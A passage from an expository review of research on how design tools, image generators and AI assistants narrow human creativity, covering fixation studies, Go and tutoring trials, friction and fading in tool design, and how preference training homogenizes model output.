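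Robertson and Radcliffe surveyed 212 CAD users to find out how common these effects were. They recruited the users through personal contacts and online forums, and most were experienced. About a quarter said their designs would be the same with any tool. Just over half chose an answer saying that they loved the software's power and often went beyond the requirements. Another 19% said that the software's limits, or their own limits in using it, affected their designs, mostly in a mild way.

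The 19% is probably too low. Respondents could pick only one answer, so the figure leaves out anyone who loved the software but was also limited by it. People also can't report an influence they haven't noticed. One respondent claimed that when walking through a store, they could often "tell what software certain products were designed in". If that is true, some designers who thought the requirements had fully determined their designs were mistaken.

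The survey gives less support for premature fixation, although Robertson and Radcliffe call it "quite widespread" in their conclusion. Only 13% of respondents said they would build a highly structured model straight away. When asked to imagine that they had done so and then found a better design, only 5% said they would have kept the old one. Constant CAD users gave that answer more often than others (7% versus 1%), but the difference is only about ten people. Abandoning an imaginary model is also easier than abandoning a real one. One respondent pointed out that a tight schedule can force a designer to keep the version they have already finished.

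Another respondent described something close to carry-over, fearing that modeling so early in the process had "deadened my ability to be a spontaneous thinker". This is one person's worry, and nobody measured any such loss. But CAD was the respondents' most common way of working even on immature designs, so some may have had little recent practice developing ideas without it.

Design teachers have had a similar concern. Chester, an education researcher at Griffith University, quotes Walther, Robertson and Radcliffe, who asked in 2007 whether courses that focus on technical skill with CAD end up teaching students not to be creative. Answering this would require a withdrawal test comparing students who learned with CAD to students who learned by sketching.

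Experiments have compared how people design with pencil and paper and with CAD. Vasantha et al. (2014) review this research in *Influences of Design tools on the Original and Redesign process* and report that most comparisons favor pencil and paper for early ideas. Many found that people produced more concepts on paper, and Stones and Cassidy (2010) found that the concepts were also more diverse. One proposed reason is that a rough sketch is ambiguous, so designers can see things in it that they didn't intend, while a CAD drawing looks finished. But Won (2001) found that designers reinterpreted their drawings more often with CAD because they could change them quickly. The conference paper *Observing creative behaviours* (2009) describes CAD's role in creative design as contested.

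Vasantha et al. also ran an experiment in which six student designers each solved three problems. The tools were an electronic pen that records drawings on ordinary paper, a drawing tablet, and the 3D program Rhinoceros, which students could combine with Word or PowerPoint. The choice of tool had a statistically significant effect on 4 of 26 variables, including total time and time spent on detailed design. It had no statistically significant effect on the number of concepts, but an experiment with six people could miss even a large difference. Other designers then tried to improve on the recorded concepts but came up with few new ones, whichever tool they used.

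### Websites and shared code libraries

A web designer can write a page's code from scratch or start from a library, a package of ready-made code for things like menus, buttons and columns. Bootstrap, a library that came from Twitter, supplies a standard grid and look. Designers can override these defaults, but that takes time and skill. If thousands of designers keep the defaults, their sites should grow more alike.

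Goree, Crandall and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design*, tested whether sites had done so. They turned archived homepages into images and compared them in pairs. Their main sample covered 100 large companies, with a snapshot every 15 days from 2003 to 2019. They used three measures of distance:

- **Color.** How much "work" it would take to turn one page's mix of colors into the other's, where swapping similar colors counts as less work than swapping very different ones.
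- **Layout.** The cost of adding, deleting and altering boxes until one page's arrangement of nested boxes matches the other's.
- **Overall appearance.** The difference between the outputs of a neural network that had learned to tell the 100 companies' pages apart, and could also pick up textures and shapes.

On all three measures, pages became less alike until about 2007 and more alike after that. The average distance between pages fell by 32% for color from 2008 to 2019, by 44% for layout from 2010 to 2019, and by 30% for overall appearance from 2007 to 2019. Each period starts in a different year, and if those years were the peaks, starting there makes the falls look as large as possible.

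The result for layout is more secure. Goree and colleagues repeated the analysis on popular sites and on sites nominated for the Webby Awards, and layouts converged in both samples. Colors grew further apart on average.

Shared libraries may be one reason websites came to look more alike. Over the same years, the code that companies used on their own pages became less alike, while the libraries they used overlapped more. Library overlap correlated with similarity in overall appearance at 0.77, but the share of sites that supported mobile phones correlated with it even more strongly, at 0.84. Two things that rise over many years will correlate even if neither causes the other, so these correlations can't show which explanation is right.

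Goree and colleagues also checked whether sites that shared a particular library had more similar layouts. Pairs that shared Bootstrap did, but they made up only 287 of the 65,703 pairs in this analysis. Even if each of those pairs had been identical, the average distance between layouts would have been less than half a percent lower. Direct use of Bootstrap therefore can't explain much of the convergence, though other sites may have imitated its look. Pairs that shared jQuery, by far the most widely shared library, had slightly less similar layouts.

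Interviews with 11 experienced web designers support several rival explanations for the convergence in web design. After the iPhone appeared in 2007, pages increasingly had to fit screens of any size, which is easier with simple layouts. In 2015, Google began favoring pages that work well on phones. Clients also took more interest in their websites, which pressured designers to follow branding guidelines and avoid unusual colors. Much of the convergence may therefore be a response to search rankings and to what visitors and clients wanted. Some of it probably helped visitors, who can use a familiar layout without having to learn it.

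One designer who was interviewed still tends to mix colors in multiples of 51, despite knowing there is no longer any need. The habit comes from the "web-safe" palette, which early web designers often used because it displayed correctly on different monitors. The palette allowed only six values each for red, green and blue, all multiples of 51, which makes 216 colors out of about 16.8 million. This is a single anecdote, but it is a clear case of a habit continuing after the constraint behind it is gone. It also fits the idea that people repeat an old choice when they meet the same situation again.

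### Sketching beside an image generator

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an image generator, which turns a written prompt into pictures, would help designers break away from an example. Sixty people with some visual design experience had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw an example avatar, a robot with 14 features that the researchers later looked for in the sketches.

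The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three groups, all of which sketched by hand. One group had only pens and paper, another could also look for inspiration in Google's image search, and the third could use the May 2023 version of Midjourney, an image generator.

Two raters counted how many of the example's features appeared in each sketch, which gave the fixation score. Raters also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types. A participant's variety score depended on how many types their sketches covered, beyond the first. The originality of a sketch depended on how many other people had drawn the same type:

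$$\text{originality} = 1 - \frac{\text{other participants with a sketch of that type}}{\text{all other participants}}$$

The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates in more familiar units. The last column gives the probability, according to their models, that the generator group really did worse than the group with no support.

| Measure | No support | Image search | Image generator | Probability that the generator did worse |
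|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features shared with the example, out of 14 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | Over 99% |
| Number of sketches | Baseline | 39% fewer | 19% fewer | 76% |
| Variety | Baseline | 32% lower | 25% lower | 86% |
| Originality, from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 97% |

The finding on fixation is the strongest. People with the generator copied about one and a half more features from the example than people with no support. However, image search had nearly the same effect, and the difference between the two tools (4.6 and 4.9 features) is well within the margin of error. The results are therefore weak evidence against AI in particular, but they suggest that looking at finished pictures of any kind can keep designers close to the example.

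The evidence that the generator group drew fewer sketches is much weaker. The group's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about half the baseline to 30% above it. The drop also seems to come from time spent writing prompts and looking at images, because it disappeared when Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent sketching. Variety was lower partly because people drew less. With the same number of sketches, the generator group still scored slightly lower on variety, but the evidence for this is thin.

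The loss of originality is small, and the researchers call it negligible. An average sketch from the generator group shared its type with about 10 of the other 59 participants, compared with about 8 for people without support. Because the score compares each person with everyone in the experiment, it could understate how much the generator group converged. If many people in that group had drawn the same unusual figure, it would still have looked original because few of the 40 people in the other conditions would have drawn it.

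Nobody rated the quality of the sketches. A high fixation score doesn't necessarily mean a bad design, since a cute robot with arms and legs may be a sensible avatar for a chatbot.

The prompts help explain the copying. Of the 117 prompts participants wrote, 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox", and many also took words such as "kind" and "caring" straight from the instructions. In response, 44% of Midjourney's images were humanlike robots similar to the example. One participant admitted they would "just kind of copy it and then tweak it".

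Participants' sketches also tended to contain more of the example's features when the images they had just seen contained more of them (a correlation of 0.56). This doesn't prove that the images caused the copying, because someone who already has a robot in mind will ask for images of robots, get them and draw robots. Researchers could test for causation by having Midjourney respond to some prompts with images that avoid the example's features and seeing whether the sketches change.

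The fixation score also didn't measure how closely sketches followed the generator's images. One participant typed "goddess", got pictures of women and drew three similar women's faces. The sketches closely followed those pictures but scored low on fixation because they had little in common with the example robot. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Others used the tool more freely. One began with dragons, moved on to a robot based on Einstein and ended with an abstract design that looked nothing like the example.

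The participants drew by hand, but they had Midjourney available on a laptop for the whole 20 minutes and could look at the screen as they drew. Their ideas may have come from Midjourney, so this wasn't a test of what they could produce unaided. The session ended with a questionnaire and an interview, without another round of sketching.

A withdrawal test would bring everyone back a week later, without laptops, and give them a new example and a new brief, such as designing a mascot for a library. If the generator reduced the number of sketches only by taking up time, that loss should disappear. Raters would need to compare the new sketches with the earlier Midjourney images as well as the new example, or they would miss any lasting fixation that had shifted to those images. The crossover study of 32 design students is the closest to such a test, but the students worked on the same brief in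 both sessions.

### Artists who adopted image generators

Laboratory studies like this one last an hour at most. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) followed artists for months on a large art-sharing website. They compared about 5,800 artists who had started using image generators with others who hadn't, drawing on more than 4 million artworks from over 50,000 people.

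Adopters posted about 7 extra artworks in the month they started and 15 in the next, then settled at a level still above their old one. Viewers also liked the work more. After six months, they marked an artwork as a favorite in about 3% of views, up from 2%.

Zhou and Lee measured an artwork's novelty as its distance from other artworks, separately for content (what it shows) and visual style. Average novelty fell on both measures, meaning the works became more alike. The most unusual works also became less novel in style but more novel in content, though the increase in content novelty was only marginally significant.

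Higher output could explain the rise at the extremes. An artist who posts twice as many pictures has twice as many chances to post a very strange one, without being more inventive. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, tested this with 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023. Their method can be pictured in two dimensions as a rubber band stretched around a set of points, where each point is an artwork positioned by its subject. The works that touch the band are the most unusual.

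After Midjourney's release, artists who used AI produced on average about 2.2% more works with unusual subjects than similar artists who didn't. When Zhou and colleagues cut the number of works by AI users to match the other group's, the AI users had about 2.1% fewer works with unusual subjects. The AI users found more unusual subjects by making more pictures, though each picture was slightly less likely to have one. The researchers found no other sign that working with AI made people more inventive.

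The unusual works also came from more people. Among artists who later used AI, the top 10% of contributors produced nearly 35% of these works before the generators appeared. That share rose at first, then fell to about 23% by late 2023, while the equivalent share among other artists stayed above 30%. The fall followed the release of Stable Diffusion, a generator that people could download and adapt to their niche interests. An adaptable tool may therefore narrow a group's range less than a fixed one, though other tools and techniques were also spreading at the time.

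The artists chose whether to adopt AI. The researchers matched them on past output and prominence, but they say their results suggest a causal effect rather than prove one. Most people on the site are hobbyists, so professionals might behave differently.

These results concern art that people posted while they had the generators, so they don't show whether adopters' handmade work narrowed too. The website's data could support a rough test, because artists often tag the pieces they made with AI. Researchers could measure how adopters' untagged pieces changed after they started using AI, and compare that with the change in other artists' work over the same months. Undisclosed AI use would make the result less reliable, but a shift toward Midjourney's typical style in pictures that people really made by hand would be good evidence that using AI had influenced their handmade work.

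### Websites built by prompting

People can now build a website by describing it to a language model, a practice known as vibe coding. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, argue that this could make sites more alike than shared libraries have. A prompt like "a playful website for children" leaves the layout, colors and typefaces open, so the model chooses them. The user may think anything is possible and not notice that the model has used the same familiar patterns, whereas someone who adopts a library such as Bootstrap presumably knows that they have.

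Shin and colleagues' main example is a landing page for a Japanese retail chain. The models produced a sparse, minimalist layout and justified it as a Japanese preference, although research on web design has found that people in Japan tend to prefer pages dense with information. Shin and colleagues describe this as global defaults overriding a regional preference. Agarwal and colleagues found something similar when GPT-4o kept suggesting Christmas to Indian writers, but here the user can't type something else first, because the model presents a whole page. A person who can't read the code may find it hard to change anything fundamental.

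This single example doesn't show how often it happens. Shin and colleagues reviewed 63 sources, 50 of them blog posts, forum threads and similar material, and one of the researchers spent a week trying six tools. They didn't compare sites people built with and without such tools. Their account of how homogenization could happen is plausible, but testing it would require applying something like Goree and colleagues' layout measure to sites that different people built from similar prompts.

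The tools in the walkthrough required little input from users. Most produced a site immediately or after stating a short plan, and only Replit asked for more detail when a prompt was too short. Switching to a different model may not add much variety, since *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that five language models gave similar ideas for the same design problems.

### Constraints and suggestions compared

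None of these studies compared constraints with suggestions on the same task and with similar groups of designers, so the evidence can't show which narrows design more. The best experiment tested suggestions, while the evidence on constraints comes mostly from surveys, interviews and trends over time. The 44% fall in layout distance and the one and a half extra features in people's sketches are measured on different scales.

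CAD and code libraries seem to narrow design differently from images that come from a search or a generator. The libraries and CAD mainly make some designs take more effort than others, so designers may settle for one they know isn't the best. The images mainly cause fixation, in which designers stay close to examples they have seen. If this is right, the effect of effort should largely end when designers stop using the tool, but fixation could last for some time.

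The only hints of a lasting effect come from two people who worked under constraints: a CAD user who feared losing their spontaneity and a web designer who still counts in 51s. Both belonged to groups in which most people had many years of experience. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues' participants had Midjourney for only 20 minutes, which is hardly long enough to form a habit.

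## Choosing a form of help that leaves users able to judge

The designer of an assistant decides when to offer help, what the help includes, how many options to show, how much effort it takes to accept one, and when to phase out the help. A teacher or an employer often makes a sixth choice, which is what to reward users for. Only some of the experiments on these choices tested people after the help ended. The others show how to keep people's work varied while they have help, which is useful, but they don't show how well people would choose alone.

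### When help arrives

Users who try something first have work of their own to compare with the tool's suggestion. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested where a person's contribution makes the most difference to stories written mainly by AI. Each story went through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. GPT-4 Turbo did all four jobs for some stories and people did all four for others. For the rest, people did one job and the model did the other three.

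The researchers scored diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt. All-human stories scored 0.53 and all-AI stories 0.19. When a person wrote only the plan, diversity was 0.36, and judges rated the stories about as creative as the all-AI ones. When people only reviewed the AI's drafts, diversity was 0.21, barely above the all-AI score. When people revised the drafts themselves, diversity rose to 0.40. Those stories got lower creativity ratings, but with about two dozen stories per condition, the drop wasn't statistically significant.

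Users therefore seem to contribute little variety when a tool writes first and they comment afterward. Li and colleagues measured only the finished stories, so their results don't show whether the planners became better at writing alone.

Adding a help button doesn't ensure people make a serious attempt before pressing it. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solving puzzles either pressed a button for help or received it from a timer. Button users had been idle for an average of 4.7 seconds when help came, compared with 7.3 seconds for timer users. The button users may have worked hard before pausing, but a designer who wants a real first attempt will probably have to require one.

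*Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization* (2026) proposes an experiment that would directly test the effect of when help arrives. One group would get help immediately, another would get the same help after exploring alone, and a third would get none. Everyone would then work without help, and the researchers would use entropy to measure how varied their strategies were.

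### Learning from AI between games

Go and chess players study with AI programs and then play without them, so they often get the programs' help long after their own attempt. Their games are a large record of moves they chose without help. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go, and professionals soon began to study with programs of similar strength.

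Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong program to compare each move with the best one available. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded games earlier in a match. Before strong AI, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the researchers' quality index, and afterward the gap shrank to 0.09 points.

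Memorizing the program's moves can't fully explain this improvement. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice, and it rose after move 20, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) also reports that professionals, like the programs, now sustain positions in which distant parts of the board depend more on one another. There is no comparison group, since every professional could study with AI. Even so, these results are strong evidence that people can improve their judgment with a tool and then use that judgment without the tool.

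At the same time, their openings became more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the first eight moves that professionals played in each corner of the board. For about 15 years, the four most common sequences made up 8% to 13% of play. After a strong program became publicly available in February 2017, their share rose to as much as 37%. The chance that two randomly chosen sequences would match rose from about 0.5% to 5%, the equivalent of going from 200 equally common sequences to 20.

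The new sequences gave both players more even chances, so some of this narrowing reflected good judgment. The narrowing was also strongest among the top players, who were the least likely to copy moves they didn't understand. Players spent less time on these standard sequences and more on the later, less predictable stages of the game.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a much smaller role for AI. Across 118,348 games since 1600, variety in the first two moves was lowest in 2012, before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when strong AI arrived. Beheim calls the disruption modest and short-lived. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, notes that the earlier decline in variety accompanied a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones. It warns against blaming AI for convergence that may come from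 how information travels.

These findings are compatible. The first two moves usually just claim a corner each, while Choi and colleagues measured how players fight over a corner. Beheim also found that the most popular pair of first moves had fewer common continuations after AI arrived. The disruption was short-lived in that openings stopped changing so quickly from year to year, which would also happen if players had settled on the new ones for good.

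Ordinary players may gain less from this kind of study. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed 52,000 people on the chess site Lichess, where players can have AI analyze a finished game. Analyzing losses was associated with better play, and analyzing wins with worse play. Both associations disappeared when the researchers adjusted for motivation, which they could only infer.

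The variety of openings across the site fell by 0.14 standard deviations in the 15 days after updates to the analysis feature. It rose by 0.19 after unrelated updates, so openings evidently shift for other reasons too. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that help is harmless, or useful, just because it comes after the user's own attempt.

### What the help gives

A tool can help by giving the answer, a finished example, a question or a general method. The largest trial comparing answers with hints is reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practiced math in one of three ways. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat assistant. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and included input from teachers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The control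 group had only its textbooks and notes. The practice took four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the semester's math, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The students then took an exam without any AI.

| Group | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

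Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the unrestricted assistant as a "crutch". The guarded version, GPT Tutor, largely removed the harm, but students who used it did much better in practice without a clear gain in the exam. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have thought both were helping students learn. Because GPT Tutor combined hints with teachers' input, the trial can't show how much either contributed.

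*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports a math experiment in which people who got hints from an AI tutor later did better on their own than people who had worked without AI agents. The 315 participants answered two problems, and most then discussed each one with AI agents for five minutes. One agent was a tutor that gave hints and asked follow-up questions. Others played fellow students who made typical mistakes. After a minute of Tetris, everyone solved similar problems alone. People who had worked without agents got about 42% right, compared with 48% for those who had only the fellow students, 59% for those with only the tutor and 65% for those with both. The last two groups didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that adding error-prone peers to a tutor helps.

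The control group in this experiment got no feedback and no five-minute lesson, so the tutor's advantage was easier to achieve than in the Turkish school. The test also came a minute later and used the same kinds of problem with different numbers. So the school trial is the better guide to the effects of a term with a tutor.

These tutors responded to what the person had just written. Kumar and colleagues' earlier study gave everyone the same fixed text, and coached participants did worse afterward. Designers should be wary of offering a list of tips, even if it looks more educational than an answer. Studying finished examples can also work, as Lira and colleagues found with letter writing.

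### How many options, and how different

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers who could get up to five AI story ideas wrote stories about as similar as those of writers who could get only one. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, suspected that this was because the ideas all came from one prompt and were too alike. They had GPT-4o write 300 plots as ten personas with different backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for plots from Doshi and Hauser's original prompt. The original prompt ran on GPT-4, so the change of model may explain part of the difference.

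Ninety-seven people then wrote stories with access to no plot ideas, one, or up to five. The stories in the groups with ideas were no more alike than those in the group without. In the one-idea group, similarity to the group's average story was 0.5 points lower than in the group without ideas, with a margin of error from about 1.4 lower to 0.4 higher. That rules out a rise as large as the 0.87 points Doshi and Hauser reported.

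Wan and Kalman also found evidence that writers given one idea produced more varied stories than writers working alone (p = 0.019), but the evidence was weaker when they used one score per story (p = 0.064). The experiment had no group given ideas from a single prompt, so the case for personas depends on a comparison with people in a different study.

Kumar and colleagues tested another way to add variety by having 247 people write two short essays alone, with one AI assistant, or with two assistants in different roles. For an argumentative essay, one of the two assistants raised counterarguments and the other checked logic and evidence. The average similarity of people's ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one assistant and two fell just short of significance (p =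 0.065). According to an AI grader, using either one or two assistants improved the essays.

People with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often than people with one, and one person complained that suggestions popping up from both made it harder to focus. Two clearly different options may therefore be better than a long list or many advisers.

Designers can vary options between users or on one user's screen. If each writer sees one idea from a varied pool, the group's ideas should stay varied, but no writer gets to compare ideas. Showing everyone the same two contrasting ideas gives each person practice in choosing, but could still pull the group toward those two. A tool meant to protect both the group's range and each user's judgment needs to show each user contrasting ideas and vary those ideas between users. Neither study tested what people wrote after the help ended.

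### How much friction

Friction is any extra step between a suggestion and its acceptance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested steps that make people think, such as committing to a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. People who took these steps accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw the recommendation with an explanation. This matters because many products offer explanations as their main protection against blind trust.

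The designs that protected people best from the AI's mistakes tended to be the ones they liked and trusted least. The benefit was larger among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may be least helpful to the users who are most likely to accept whatever they are shown. Because the AI was present throughout, the experiment measured how well people judged its advice but did not test how they would decide alone.

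The extra step has to involve a decision, since retyping code taught Shen and Tamkin's participants no more than pasting it. Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, suggests steps that require more thought. Users could state their goal before the AI responds, look at alternatives before accepting its first answer, and see how close their work is to what the AI typically produces, which they can't easily find out by themselves. These proposals still need testing, and warning users that their work is typical could push them to be odd for its own sake.

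### When help fades

None of the experiments in this section reduced help gradually, so the case for fading depends on related evidence. In Winstein and Schmidt's experiment and Kazemitabaar and colleagues' programming course, learners who had help only part of the time did about as well as their comparison groups, or better, after the help ended.

Users can do worse when help is removed suddenly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI users then lost access to it, and everyone did the same further problems alone. The AI users performed worse and were less persistent than the control group. But the control group had just solved 12 problems by hand, and people get better at fractions with practice, so the AI users may have missed that improvement without losing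 any skill. Fading the help out gradually would give users some of that practice before it ended.

A designer also has to decide what triggers each reduction in help. A fixed schedule is simple, but it will be too fast for some users and too slow for others. Reducing help according to performance seems fairer, provided the tool measures how users perform without help. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), board game players with AI help finished with an average of 27.3 of the game's 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for players without it. But the players who did best with help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). A tool that withdrew help from whoever was scoring well would have withdrawn it from many players who weren't ready to play alone.

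One practical solution is to switch the help off for a random fifth of tasks from the start, with the user's knowledge. These tasks provide practice and show whether the user is ready for less help. If the quality of the user's work stays high on them, the share of tasks without help can rise. However, gradually reducing help may do little about fixation.

### What earns a reward

People may accept a tool's first suggestion because they have no incentive to do otherwise. In Jo and Raghavan's April 2026 experiment, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, 200 people wrote short stories after up to five minutes of planning alone. Half had an AI assistant. Within each half, some could earn a bonus for originality and the others for technical quality.

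For people rewarded for originality, the AI's first drafts had an average similarity of 0.39, while the stories they submitted averaged 0.26. Stories by people with the same incentive and no AI averaged 0.22, so editing recovered about three-quarters of the lost variety. The originality bonus made a significant difference to variety only among people with AI.

The gain in variety came from using less of the AI's text. People rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time prompting, but the extra time didn't make their stories more varied when the amount of copying was the same. Those who copied little wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI. People with more AI experience tended to copy more.

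The two groups also had different instructions and bonuses. One was told to stand out among thousands of competition entries, and the most original quarter earned $2 to $7. The other wrote for an A in a class, which earned $2.50. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of these differences. Rewarding originality could also produce work that is strange but not good, so a teacher would want to reward quality as well.

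### A chord-suggestion tool

Suppose a school wants a tool that suggests chords for students' melodies, and students who can choose chords alone by the end of term. One student has written a tune in C major that rests on the note G in its second bar. She picks a C major chord before the tool shows any suggestions. The tool then prompts her to decide whether the bar should sound settled or keep moving, and plays three chords that contain a G. C major sounds settled here, E minor is darker, and E flat major comes from outside the key.

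The tool shows the student its suggested chords in random order, and her classmates see different sets. She has to hear at least two of the chords under her melody before choosing, and she can keep her own chord instead. The tool is off for one tune in five at first, and for more of them as long as the tunes she writes without it stay good. Her teacher grades how well the chords suit the melody and gives extra credit for a surprising choice that works.

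Each of these decisions could be a mistake, and the school should know in advance what would reveal it.

| Choice | Setting | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When help arrives | After the student's own chord | Students enter any chord within a second or two to unlock the suggestions |
| What it gives | A question, then chords to compare | On a new melody without the tool, they choose no better than a class that never had it |
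| How many options | Three contrasting chords, varied between students | They mostly take whichever chord comes first, or the class's unaided tunes use fewer chord patterns than the other class's |
| Friction | Hear two chords before choosing | They accept deliberately bad suggestions as often as students who can skip this step |
| Fading | More unaided tunes as these hold up | Quality drops at each reduction and doesn't recover |
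| Reward | Fit, plus credit for surprise | Listeners who don't know the grading scheme find the surprising chords worse |

Detecting some of these signs requires a comparison class, while others appear in the tool's records within days. The school should look for the quick ones first, because a student who enters junk chords to unlock the suggestions isn't getting the practice that the other settings depend on.

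### Users who only want the result

Many people who use a chord tool don't want to learn harmony. Someone making a birthday video may need a pleasant progression by tonight, and forcing them to guess first would waste their time. This person wants the kind of immediate gain that Turkish students got from unrestricted help during practice, which was 48%, and has no later exam to take. People reasonably depend on tools for many things they never intend to do by hand.

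This is a good objection to putting friction and fading into every tool. It is weaker when the user is still responsible for the result. A programmer who wants only working code still has to notice when the code is wrong, and AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind on that skill. The user's preference also can't settle the matter alone when others, such as a school or a hospital, rely on the skill.

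Even if users want only a result, that doesn't justify giving them all the same one. If a million people accept the same four suggested chords, each may be satisfied while listeners get duller music. Varying the suggestions between users could reduce this problem without giving them extra work, as long as the alternatives are equally good. Of the six choices, this is the easiest to defend in a tool for people in a hurry.

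A tool could ask new users whether they want to learn or to finish quickly, and let them switch later. Many will keep whichever mode is already selected, so the default should fit the setting. A school's version should put practice first, while a video editor's should put results first. Designers should be careful about relying on satisfaction scores to choose between the modes. People tend to dislike steps that slow them down, even when those steps protect their judgment, so a company that keeps only what users rate highly may remove these steps even for the people who came to learn.

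## How training sets an assistant's defaults

User ratings affect what an AI assistant says, as well as which features a company keeps. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, which lets it continue a passage in many of the ways people might. Its developers then train it to act as an assistant, usually by the method described in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). People compare answers, and a second model (the preference model) learns to predict which ones they prefer. Its predictions become the reward in further training. Developers now also use machine-written examples based on a set of principles, but human feedback is still central.

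### How ratings narrow the output

Suppose raters compare two openings for a birthday toast, and 60% prefer a joke while 40% prefer a memory. An assistant trained on these ratings gets the highest average reward by always opening with the joke, so memory openings can disappear from its output even though 40% of raters preferred them.

Developers usually limit this by penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behavior. If training then finds the best possible balance, the probability of an answer *y* is

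$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *p*₀ is the original model's probability, *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. With the standard method of turning comparisons into rewards, a 60–40 preference for the joke makes its reward 0.41 higher than the memory's. If the original model used both equally often, the joke appears in 60% of toasts when *β* is 1, but in 98% when *β* is 0.1. This is one reason InstructGPT, which OpenAI tuned on human feedback, gave writers more repetitive suggestions than GPT-3 did.

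A model trained this way can often still produce the rarer answers, but a user who doesn't ask for variety will mostly get the common ones. When Jain and colleagues had three models write metaphors about time, the models repeatedly compared it to a river. When the researchers told the models which elements to vary, such as tone and point of view, the answers covered 1.6 to 3.5 times as much area on a two-dimensional map of their meanings.

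Jain and colleagues' method sorts each request by type before asking for variety, because people want variety in stories but not in the answers to arithmetic problems. Making all of a model's output more random would cause it to get some arithmetic wrong.

### Models that resemble each other

Using a different company's assistant may not help much. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model listed creative uses for ten objects and answered 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. The study grouped the models into nine release periods and compared models from different providers within each period, using embedding distance (one minus cosine similarity).

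The average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last on the creative uses. It fell much less on the real requests, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To stop providers with many models from dominating, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period, and the trend was downward every time.

Response length could explain part of the larger fall. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as a single text, and longer lists tend to look more alike. If newer models' lists are longer, they would score as more similar even if the ideas in them were not. The researchers say they still need to check for this effect.

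The study also doesn't identify a cause. Ratings may contribute, but companies also train on overlapping text, use similar methods and sometimes train one model on another's answers.

### Effort against fit

Users can correct an assistant's default, but that takes effort. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this trade-off mathematically. The table applies the model's variables to people who want help with a work email and prefer different lengths.

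| Variable | Meaning | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | What this user wants | Their preferred length |
| μ | The average preference, which is also the assistant's default | 100 words |
| σ | How much preferences vary (standard deviation) | 20 words |
| σ_U | How vague the user's instructions are | The user chooses this |
| λ | The cost of giving instructions, relative to the value of a better fit | 1, counting lengths in units of 20 words |
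| Γ | The cost of writing the email alone | So high that everyone uses the assistant |

The assistant's output is a weighted average of the user's instructions and the default, and vaguer instructions give the default more weight. Each user chooses σ_U to minimize

$$\text{average of }(\text{output}-\theta)^2 \;+\; \lambda\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_U^2}\right)$$

The first part is the loss from a poor fit, and the second is the effort of explaining what one wants. Perfectly exact instructions would take infinite effort, so nobody gives them.

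With these numbers, the 61% of users who prefer between about 83 and 117 words give no instructions and accept 100. A user who wants 140 words gives instructions but gets 131 on average. Email lengths have only about half the variance of users' preferred lengths.

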